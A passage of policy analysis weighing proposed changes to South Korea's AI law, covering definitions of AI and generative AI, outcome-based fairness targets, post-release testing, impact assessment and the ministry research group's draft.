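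ITIF would limit the Act to systems that use machine learning and work from "parameters unknown to the provider or user". This would exclude ordinary spreadsheets, but the new wording is also unclear. If only the user has to be unaware of the parameters, the definition could cover almost any machine-learning product whose seller keeps its workings secret. If both the provider and the user have to be unaware of them, a lender could avoid the Act by using a simple model whose weights its engineers can read. An unfair rejection by a simple model harms an applicant just as much as one by a complex model. Keeping the broad definition and specifying which uses carry duties would be safer.

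The federation's proposal for generative AI is more convincing. It would limit the term to AI whose purpose is to create things such as text, pictures and video, which follows the ordinary meaning of the word. A tool that only produces a credit score would not be generative AI, but it could still count as high-impact.

Outcome-based duties would replace much of the paperwork with targets. Under ITIF's plan, each ministry would set measurable targets for AI in its own field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, the national measurement institute, would design the tests. For hiring, a target might resemble the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which regulators look more closely if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. If a tool passed 30% of men, it would have to pass at least 24% of women to meet the guideline.

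A number like this is easier to check than a duty to manage risks properly. But the results depend on who applies and how each employer uses the scores, so the seller may not know whether it complies until the tool has been in use for months. A seller could also adjust its tool to meet the target without fixing other forms of unfairness. Targets would work best as a safe harbour, in which a company that meets them can assume it has satisfied part of its duty to manage risks, while people can still challenge other harms.

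ITIF's proposal for testing after release has a similar timing problem. If the Korean safety institute tested hiring tools already on the market and published its findings, companies would learn which faults to look for in their next product. But a company that has to decide in January whether to launch can't use the results of a test in June. The institute also has only six technical evaluators, so it could examine only a small share of products. Testing is a good way to find out whether the rules work, but companies still need rules they can read in advance.

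Jeong, the parliamentary researcher, wants lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of a new rule before they pass it. This would help most with bills from Assembly members, who don't have to analyse the effects of regulations they propose, as ministries already do. The assessment should cover exemptions as well as duties. For example, a bill that frees companies from marking AI-generated backgrounds would save them money but could make some fakes harder to recognise.

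### The research group's draft

The ministry's research group is in the best position to turn these ideas into law. Lee Sang-yong, a professor at Konkuk University, chairs the group and leads its academic and legal panel. Jung Ji-eun, who runs the policy-technology company Codit, leads the industry panel, and the lawyer Choi Ho-woong leads the civil society panel. According to Electronic Times, the ministry has already consulted companies, academics and consumer organisations outside the group about its draft.

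The draft's two main aims, clearer roles and minimum regulation, could conflict in the bank's case because the definition that protects loan applicants would bring more businesses under the Act. Exempting ordinary office tools would reduce the conflict.

The group prefers to rely on existing law for AI agents for now, supported by guidelines that the ministry and the data protection commission are preparing. It reasons that no other jurisdiction, including the EU, has specific rules on agents yet. Waiting is sensible under Kaplow's approach, because lawmakers don't yet know which agent problems will be common. But guidelines can't determine who pays when an agent orders the wrong goods, so companies and customers will remain unsure for longer.

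Companies could also have to adapt to new guidelines and, soon afterwards, to new definitions. The ministry hopes to finish its revised high-impact guidelines in January 2027, but the research group's new definitions would need an amendment, which may come later. Ha Jung-woo, the vice chair of the presidential council, promised in November to make AI legislation more consistent so that companies can predict it and the public can feel safe. A practical first step would be to publish a timetable for the guidelines, the two missing notices and the amendment, with a transition period for any company that had followed the earlier version in good faith.
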